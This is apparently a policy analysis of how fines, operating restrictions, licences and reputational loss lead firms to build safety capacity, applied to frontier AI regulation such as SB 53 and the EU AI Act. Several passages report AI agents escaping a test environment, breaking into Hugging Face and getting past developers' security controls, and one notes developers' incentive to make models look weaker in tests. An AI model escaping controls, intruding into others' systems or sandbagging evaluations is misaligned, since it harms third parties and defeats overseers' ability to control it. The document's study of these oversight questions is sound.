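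Even so, only the European fine is large enough to pay for a safety department. Suppose that keeping a promise delays a new model by a day, and that the delay costs the developer just 1% of that day's revenue. For Anthropic, that is $1.8 million, more than the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A developer that cared only about the fine would release the model and pay. A court might count each missing assessment as a separate violation, but it would take a great many violations to change the decision.

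The British evidence therefore applies best to the EU law, where the maximum fine also rises with the firm's size. It gives little reason to expect much from a $1 million maximum. The ICO's old maximum of £500,000 was also small for a large company, but the British firms that responded to the first reform could already anticipate the higher one.

### The first European requests

A 3% ceiling on fines matters only if a regulator enforces it. The EU's AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler's firm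 represents AI companies before European regulators, so it benefits if those companies take the requests seriously. But Mätzler also describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August, so the change of tone is probably real.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build products on other companies' models. These channels could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspections, because employees and business customers often know about a problem long before officials do.

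A request for information is several steps from a fine, but it gives a provider an immediate reason to employ people who can document its tests, because the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than the fine. In early December, Mätzler was still using the August requests as evidence of what the AI Office expects.

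### Fining a developer for breaking its own promises

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists topics the framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but leaves most of the substance to the developers. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

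*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law, SB 53, at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets risk tiers from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project considers the omission especially serious for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

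OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older policy that it also maintains, and rated Astra's cyber risk at that policy's highest level. According to the Midas Project, the older policy doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, gives the company a fair amount of discretion over how it uses and reports risk tiers. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but does not promise to publish the tier.

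OpenAI therefore has a plausible defence on the missing tiers. The missing assessment of loss of control would be harder to defend, because OpenAI lists loss of control among the risks it currently assesses for severity and probability. SB 53 also separately requires developers to summarise the assessments they make under their framework, along with the results. If the whole case succeeded and a court counted one violation per release, the fines would total at most $3 million. If the court counted each of the four risks separately for each release, the maximum would be $12 million.

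The two sides had already argued over wording in February, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI called the policy's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026), and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. That dispute may partly explain the careful phrasing of the new framework, which appeared three months later, although lawyers would probably have written it cautiously anyway.

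#### The reward for promising less

Fining developers for breaking their safety frameworks encourages them to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken its framework, while one that promises five and runs five has complied. Raising the maximum fine, the usual remedy when fines are too weak, strengthens both incentives and could therefore lead to frameworks with fewer commitments.

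Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that companies already promise less in the documents they publish to comply with SB 53 than in their voluntary policies. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to meet it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It presents its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says that the framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Both companies may do more than their legal documents promise, but California can't fine them under SB 53 if they stop doing the extra work. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has an interest in showing that the law is too weak, but anyone can read the documents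 and compare them.

The fine alone can hardly explain why companies are cautious about what they promise. A company that earns $1 million in minutes would not redesign its policies to avoid losing that amount. A broken promise can do more damage than the fine if it is used as evidence of carelessness in a lawsuit or as the basis for a claim that the company misled the public. Companies would therefore have some reason to write frameworks that promise little even if SB 53 had no fines.

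Dean Ball, whose proposal for private certification appears above, has also defended SB 53's flexible approach. Gallagher agrees with Ball that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical details, but wants an independent body to write them, as one does for accountants. The published frameworks do allow outsiders to check some things. The Midas Project found the missing tiers without any special access. According to Hiscott and colleagues, it has also argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law when it released Grok 4.5.

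Outsiders can find fewer violations when developers' promises are vague. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers' frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, whereas risk management in aviation and nuclear power has them. The EU has tried to set a minimum standard for these frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Officials can then object to weak promises as well as broken ones. This should produce more safety capacity than California's rule does, if the AI Office has staff who can recognise a weak promise.

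#### Incidents outside the trigger

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July exposed another gap, because it did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A loss of control is reportable under the law if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily.

California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued in November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted losing control of its agents more than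 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state considers risky. OpenAI answered that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July.

Those profits could far exceed anything the state could collect under SB 53. The older laws also cover more conduct, since a company can mislead the public about its safeguards without breaking its published framework. But they give developers less guidance about what to build. A developer can learn from the complaint that its monitoring should be better, but not how good it has to be.

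In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This duty would give developers a reason to employ people to watch agents during tests, which the current law does little to encourage. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would exclude agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, as the state alleges some did. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

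## Licences and orders that restrict a firm's business

A firm can settle a fine by paying it, but an operating restriction keeps reducing its revenue until a regulator agrees that the firm has changed. The regulator can specify the required changes in detail, down to which executive must sign a quarterly report.

Suppose a restriction costs a firm $50 million a month in lost profit. With 100 extra control staff, who cost $2 million a month, the firm would need 20 months to meet the regulator's conditions. With 300, at $6 million a month, it would need 12. The larger team reduces the total cost from $1,040 million to $672 million, so the firm has good reason to hire it. A fine that the firm has already paid gives it no such reason to hurry. But if the business would be worth only $500 million once it was free of the restriction, the owner would do better to close it and dismiss the safety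 staff.

A firm that needs an *entry licence* can't start selling until it meets the conditions, so it has to build its controls before it has customers. A *suspension* stops a business that is already running. A *growth cap* lets a firm keep the business it has but not add to it. A *conduct order* lets a firm keep selling and growing but requires it to run particular controls, which an outsider usually checks. A suspension affects existing customers at once, but they hardly notice a growth cap, so a regulator can keep a cap in place for years.

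### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay two federal regulators and Los Angeles $185 million in penalties, about three days' profit. It had already dismissed some 5,300 employees over this, and within weeks of the settlement it dropped the sales targets in its branches.

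The Federal Reserve added a cap on Wells Fargo's growth on 2 February 2018. Until the bank improved its governance and risk management, its assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Its board had 60 days to submit plans, and an independent reviewer had to check that the bank had carried them out. Wells Fargo initially expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300–400 million, about twice the amount of the 2016 penalties.

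The cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted more than seven years, until 3 June 2025. At the end of 2024 the bank still had about $1.93 trillion in assets, while Bank of America had grown by 43% since 2017 and JPMorgan Chase by 58%. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast as Bank of America, it would have had about $860 billion more. It earned roughly 1% a year on its assets, so by the end the cap may have been costing it more than $8 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because a bank with its record might have grown slowly anyway.

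Wells Fargo says it added about 10,000 people to its risk and control work after 2018 and increased its annual spending on that work by about $2.5 billion. No bank would spend that much just to avoid another $185 million penalty. In February 2020, Wells Fargo did pay a much larger penalty, $3 billion, to settle criminal and civil investigations of the same sales practices. But that was a single payment equal to about eight weeks' profit, while the asset cap kept costing the bank money for another five years.

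The new staff took a long time to fix the bank's failings. In September 2021, more than three years into the cap, another regulator fined the bank $250 million over continuing problems in its mortgage business. The Federal Reserve also had to consider people outside the bank, and in April 2020 it loosened the cap so that Wells Fargo could lend more to small businesses during the pandemic.

### Cruise's driverless permits

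Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge fares throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country.

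The fines came the following year and were tiny by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false accident report. The total of $2.1 million was about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise.

Cruise reorganised quickly after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023. In December it dismissed nine managers and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce. A law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In February 2024 the company appointed its first chief safety officer, and that spring it resumed driving in other states, with human drivers.

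The new safety organisation never oversaw a commercial driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, and in February 2025 it cut about half of the remaining staff. The chief safety officer was among those who left.

General Motors said it closed Cruise because of the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year, so it might have closed even without the suspension. But the suspension gave its main rival, Waymo, more than a year to expand in San Francisco under the same state rules. The closure prevented further accidents with Cruise's cars, which may have been the right result for pedestrians, but it also broke up a safety team that General Motors had only just paid to assemble.

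### Meta's privacy order

In July 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, settled claims by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had broken an earlier privacy order. It agreed to pay $5 billion, more than a fifth of its 2018 profit, and to follow a new conduct order for 20 years.

Meta has to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch, and an outside assessor examines its privacy programme every two years. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the compliance officers must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and anyone who signs a false certificate risks personal penalties. That liability stays with the person who signed, whereas a product team can leave a fine to another department's budget.

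According to Meta, the teams that work mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred people at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023, while its total workforce grew by only about half. The company also says it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy by early 2025, well over the original penalty. Meta itself decides what counts as privacy work in these figures.

It is unclear whether the programme required by the order worked. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully and said that the assessor had found gaps, which Meta disputed. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. If the assessor accepts automated reviews, Meta can keep following the required procedure with far fewer of the staff hired to run it.

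### No comparison group

All three firms added staff or controls after a restriction, but each was under several other pressures. Wells Fargo faced more than a dozen regulatory orders and got a new chief executive in 2019. Meta had to comply with European data protection law, under which an Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion in 2023. A fair test would compare each firm with a similar one that had the same failings but only paid a fine.

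No firm had a failure comparable to Wells Fargo's or Cruise's but was only fined. Bank of America's growth gives some idea of how fast Wells Fargo might have grown without its restriction, but Bank of America had no comparable scandal to recover from. Waymo had no comparable accident, so its record is not evidence of what Cruise would have done with a fine alone. Regulators also impose their harshest restrictions on the firms with the most to fix, and those firms would have had to hire anyway. Meta's fine and order arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The order is the more natural explanation for the reviewers, because it required the reviews they do.

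There is stronger evidence about the costs of restrictions than about their effectiveness. Applying this evidence to AI also requires some care, because a regulator that capped a frontier developer's growth would know much less than the Federal Reserve did about which improvements would justify lifting the cap.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict AI models. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

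Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) compares this last step to EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission drops its investigation. The threat of withdrawal would then produce something like Meta's conduct order. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests what such an order might contain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, a provider must assign people to own, monitor and independently check its systemic risks, and to oversee how it manages them. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A commitment that specified those resources would add to safety capacity much more directly than a fine could.

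The Commission has been slow to use its strongest power, which is to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesman said on 11 September that it could do so "in extreme cases". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Three civil society groups meanwhile urged EU leaders to go through every step up to removal from the market.

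Its hesitation is understandable. A withdrawal order would cut off every European business that had built products on the model. It could also fail in court, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers such escapes at all.

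A power that nobody expects the Commission to use does little to raise safety spending. In the earlier worked example, suppose that a withdrawal would cost the developer $2,000 million but managers see only a 2% chance of one after a serious incident. L, the firm's expected loss if harm occurs, is then $40 million, far below the $200 million at which safety spending starts to pay. A partial restriction that would cost $800 million and had a 50% chance of being imposed would raise L to $400 million and lead the developer to spend $13.9 million a year on safety. Milder measures that the Commission is likely to use may therefore raise safety spending more than the threat of a recall.

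Enforcement of the EU's rules for large online platforms has been somewhat encouraging. Christoph writes that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after the rules took effect. The early cases led to no fines in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take compliance more seriously. The team that worked on these cases was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases.

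#### A small staff of evaluators

An order to withdraw a model is hard to defend unless the regulator can show what is wrong with the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives the Commission's figure of just over 40 people in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. OpenAI alone has around 200 safety staff, according to the rough estimate cited earlier.

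Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in two Commission units, one for the risks of advanced models and one for regulation and compliance. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111 if nobody left. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent experts also helps, but its members can't replace staff who follow the same developer from one release to the next.

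Announced posts can also be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that when the whole office had just over 125 people, it planned to add 35 by the end of the year. The Commission later told the European Parliament that the office had just over 140.

Even a well-staffed EU AI Office would depend partly on developers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena wants them to report these choices in a common public format, but not to be told which choices to make. Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Those teams could see the choices being made, but the EU would first have to find people to staff them.

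### American orders and proposals

The US government did not need a licensing law to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. California and members of Congress now want powers with clearer conditions, but most of these are not yet in effect.

| Power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| US Commerce Department: suspend a model on national security grounds | Used against Fable 5 in June 2026 |
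| California: state standards, outside testing, emergency shutdown | Recommendations of November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown capability and federal emergency orders | Federal bill |
| FRONTIER Act: power to block dangerous models, without binding federal standards | Federal bill |
| MONITOR Act: approval before a model's release | Federal bill |
| SAFE AI Act: government testing, safety standards and halting orders | Federal discussion draft |
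| Ban Superintelligence Act: permits for work on "advanced" AI | Federal bill |

California's proposals grew out of *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September after a series of incidents where AI agents got past their developers' security controls. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

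The recommendations followed on 18 November. The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each to write its own framework as SB 53 does. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as at release. The Governor of California also wants developers to have verified shutdown procedures and the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

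A shutdown duty would probably create useful capacity even if no official ever gave the order. The developer would need to know where its models were running, who could switch them off and how long that took, and it would need drills like the one Z.ai reported. The federal bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Neither measure could do much about a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't switch off other people's copies.

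The limit on self-improvement is harder to turn into a rule. Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new AI regulation generally, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether the limit would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Developers already use agents for such work, so the limit could stop much of their research if defined broadly, or nothing if defined narrowly.

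The SAFE AI Act takes a different approach, similar to the growth cap on Wells Fargo. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a federal AI testing body could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into its frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would be harder, because the regulator would have to measure them well and a developer would have reason to make its models look weaker in tests.

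### Whether to license frontier developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI to the US Senate in May 2023. The MONITOR Act is the closest to his proposal of the bills now before Congress. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Ban Superintelligence Act would go much further. A new federal department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, get complete access to developers' systems, and decide what "advanced" means as the technology changes (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

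The best argument for a licence is that it applies before the harm, so it can influence even a judgment-proof developer. A licence also requires the developer to show before release that its model is safe enough, rather than leaving a victim to show after an accident that the developer was careless. The developer needs testers to produce this evidence of safety. Because its rivals must meet the same conditions, it loses less business by testing properly.

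Opponents worry that licences protect established companies. If a licence cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in less than seven hours at its recent rate of revenue, whereas a startup with $100 million in sales would spend half its revenue on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry further, and would fail anyway as training costs fell and more people could build capable models. Requiring licences only of the largest developers answers much of the first objection but makes the second more pressing, because a model below the threshold in one year might match the previous year's most dangerous one.

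Standards can become outdated as quickly as thresholds. Ziosi (2026) warns in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. This is a reason for licences to require standing controls, such as an independent release review or the ability to shut a model down, rather than a fixed list of tests. Developers will need those controls whatever the next model can do. But it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a developer ran 20 tests than to judge whether its release review is any good.

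Any licensing body also needs discretion, which officials can misuse. An agency that can hold back a model for a month can give a rival a large advantage, or punish a company the government dislikes. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but slow the agency down.

A release licence would miss some of the most serious risks, such as a model escaping during testing. It also wouldn't cover developers' use of new models in their own research before release. The SAFE AI Act would fill this gap by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It is the strongest federal proposal on this point, but also one of those that depend most on expert officials.

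Finding those officials would take time. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model more easily than it could tell a developer what to fix. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Developers can meet that deadline by signing a contract, but the auditors will need much longer to learn how the models and companies work.

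## Reputational loss and the evidence from breach disclosure

Customers and investors can punish a firm for an incident without waiting for a regulator or court to act. For this to happen, the incident has to become known, and people have to blame the firm instead of a criminal, a supplier or a careless user. The incident also has to matter to someone the firm depends on, such as a customer who can buy elsewhere or a lender who can charge more.

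Suppose an AI incident would cost a developer $1,000 million in lost business if it became public and people blamed the developer. If half of such incidents become public, and people blame the developer for 60% of those, its expected loss is $300 million per incident. In the earlier worked example, this gives a yearly safety budget of $8.1 million. A disclosure law that made 90% of incidents public would raise the expected loss to $540 million and the budget to $19.9 million. But if the victims were strangers and the developer's customers cared much less, the lost business might be only $300 million. The expected loss would then be $162 million even with the law, and the developer would spend nothing on safety.

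### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Researchers usually estimate reputational losses from share prices. They measure how much market value a firm lost when the bad news came out, then subtract fines, damages and other direct costs. In fraud cases they must also subtract the part of the fall that merely corrects an inflated price. The remainder is roughly the future business that investors expect the firm to lose.

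In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The reputational loss, which they define as lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs, was more than 7.5 times as large as all legal and regulatory penalties combined. According to a University of Washington statement, the largest losses came from customers leaving and financing becoming more expensive.

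For pollution, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found little sign of a reputational loss. American firms lost market value when they broke environmental rules, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. People who live downstream of a factory may be angry with its owner, but few of them buy the firm's products or lend it money.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found the same difference within one industry. They studied British financial firms, whose regulator announced a case only when it imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine together. The reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the fine. Firms that had harmed their customers or investors suffered this loss, while firms that had harmed third parties suffered no comparable loss.

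These results carry over to AI fairly well, because their cause is not specific to finance or pollution. A deployer whose chatbot gives its own customers bad advice should expect some of them to leave. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Reputation is therefore likely to be weakest as a sanction for harm to third parties.

Bad publicity can also influence firms that it doesn't mention. Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the US workplace safety agency, which in 2009 began publicising penalties above a certain size. Firms just above and just below the cut-off had committed similar violations, so comparing the workplaces around them separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more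 inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

Employers may have feared the reaction of their workers, whom they depend on. They may also have learned from the press release that inspectors were active nearby, in which case some of the effect came from fear of a fine. Frontier developers would probably learn less from a press release than these employers did, because developers already follow each other's troubles closely.

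### Customers stay and share prices recover

Data breaches don't seem to do much damage to most firms' reputations, even though they often harm the firms' own customers.

In 2014 criminals stole the details of 56 million payment cards from Home Depot, an American hardware chain, which did not notice for months. A journalist, Brian Krebs, broke the news in September. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, examined debit card sales at 302 of the chain's stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure. They reasoned that customers could switch most easily where the main rival, Lowe's, had a store within three miles. They compared the 188 stores with a Lowe's that close to the other 114 and found no evidence that the 188 lost sales.

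The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of roughly 15%. The figures for store visits are more informative and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Neither would reveal a loss of customers that affected all stores equally. Shoppers may also have had little reason to be angry, because American banks generally refund fraudulent card payments. Still, Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs but did not mention lost customers.

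People have reacted mildly even to more embarrassing breaches. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe research on a breach at a matchmaking website, after which users visited less and deleted more photographs, but only for a short time. They also cite a survey in which 11% of respondents said they had stopped dealing with a firm after a breach. Losing 11% of customers would hurt almost any firm, but some of those respondents may have gone back later.

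Share prices fall when firms announce breaches, but usually not by much. In an early study, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found a significant loss of market value on the day of the announcement. A later review, which Bana and colleagues summarise, put the typical short-term loss at 0.3%, apart from a few catastrophic cases. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $30 million. But if the price recovers within days, the fall reflects a brief worry among investors rather than $30 million of lost business.

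Firms can also make the news of a breach less noticeable. Bana and colleagues describe a study by Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), who found that listed firms may time breach announcements for busy news days, especially when a breach exposes very sensitive data such as health records. Some state laws allow a firm 30 to 60 days to report a breach, which gives it time to choose the day. Its share price may therefore fall less on that day than it would if investors were paying full attention.

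The slower effects may matter more. Nanyang Technological University (2026) reports that companies with credible security after a breach face lower long-term risk, and that rapid disclosure strengthens investors' confidence. This gives managers a reason to fix the problem even if the share price has already recovered. But well-run firms may be better at both repairing their systems and avoiding other trouble, so the repairs may not explain all of the difference in risk.

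Managers can also protect themselves instead of the firm. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, a conference paper from 2021, covers listed American firms from 2000 to 2017. After a state began requiring firms to disclose breaches, directors and senior managers avoided larger losses by selling their shares in time. This happened mainly at firms that had not increased their cybersecurity investment. Firms at greater risk of a breach, or in states with stricter laws, invested more. The law therefore seems to have led some firms to invest, while at others the people who could have approved the spending escaped part of the loss.

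### Software updates after California's law

Even if customers rarely leave, managers may dislike writing to thousands of people to admit a failure. Customers who receive the letter also learn that they may have grounds to sue. California enacted the first American breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. Customers could sue a firm that broke the law, so its effects reflect both publicity and liability.

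Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, collected records of the web servers that 213,810 American companies used between 2000 and 2018. The paper measures security by the age of each company's web server, the software that sends a site's pages to visitors.

To estimate the effect of California's law, Murciano-Goroff used a much smaller group of about 14,000 to 15,000 firms that ran Apache, a free web server that did not update itself. These firms, which included restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes, had mostly local customers. A florist in Ohio has few Californian customers, so California's law gave it little reason to change, and it could be compared with a florist in San Diego.

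After the law, Californian firms used software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, or about 10 to 15 days, since the average version was about a year and a half old. At firms with more than 250 employees, software was about six weeks newer. These firms had more to lose and were more likely to employ someone who could install the updates.

Murciano-Goroff found no clear effect among firms that used Microsoft's web server. But those servers reveal only the major version, so a firm could have installed every security patch without any visible change.

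Newer software is associated with fewer successful attacks. For busy healthcare websites, the predicted chance of a publicised hack in a year was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. Under the same relationship, an improvement of 1.8–2.8% would lower the odds of a hack by at most half a percent, so a firm with a 1% yearly chance would barely reduce it, to about 0.995%. The benefit could be larger if the firms that updated sooner also improved their security in ways that outsiders can't see.

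### Conflicting evidence on breaches

By 2018 every American state had a breach notification law. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, tested whether breaches fell as the laws spread. They counted publicised breaches in the 50 states and the District of Columbia each year from 2005 to 2019, using data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects official notices and media reports. A difference-in-differences comparison of states with and without a law showed no significant change in the number of breaches or of exposed records, even where the law let residents sue.

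Vaaler and Greenwood call these results "precisely estimated nulls", which is too strong. Their best estimate is a 4% fall in the number of breaches, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%, so the study could easily have failed to detect the effect of a law that prevented one breach in six. The interval for exposed records is much wider, from a fall of about 70% to more than a quadrupling.

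The comparison between states has another weakness, which Vaaler and Greenwood partly acknowledge. A state's law usually protects its residents, wherever the firm that holds their data is based. Alabama adopted its law only in 2018, but an Alabama software company with customers in California had been subject to California's law since 2003. If such firms had already improved their security because of other states' laws, comparing states with and without a law would understate the laws' effect. Murciano-Goroff avoided most of this problem by choosing firms with local customers.

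Kim, Wang and Wu (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*. They found that breaches at individual firms fell significantly as states adopted notification laws. The fall was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data or held more digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives specialising in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their computer-related internal controls.

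| Study | Sample | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murciano-Goroff | 14,000–15,000 Apache users with local customers, in and outside California | Age of web server software | 1.8–2.8% newer |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 50 states and the District of Columbia, 2005–2019 | Publicised breaches and exposed records | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues | Individual firms in states that adopted laws at different times | Breaches at each firm | Significant fall |

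All three studies used difference-in-differences, so the general method does not explain their disagreement. Differences between their samples probably explain more of it. A statewide total combines a hospital group that holds a million patient records with small firms that have little worth stealing. If the law mainly affects the hospital group, a study of individual firms is more likely to detect the improvement. Kim and colleagues also found appointments and repaired controls, which make it more believable that security really improved.

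Breach disclosure laws probably led some firms to build safety capacity, especially large firms and those with sensitive data, but the average effect across all firms was probably small. A small average effect would fit Murciano-Goroff's results and would be hard to detect in Vaaler and Greenwood's.

### More reports from fewer breaches

A disclosure law changes the share of breaches that become public, which is a problem for any study that counts them. Suppose firms in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and 30 become public. A new law leads the firms to improve their security, so the true number falls to 80, but 60% of those now become public. The recorded number rises from 30 to 48 even though security has improved.

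A much smaller change in reporting can hide the improvement altogether. If the share that becomes public rises only from 30% to 37.5%, the recorded number stays at 30. Difference-in-differences can't remove this problem, because reporting improves when and where the law takes effect.

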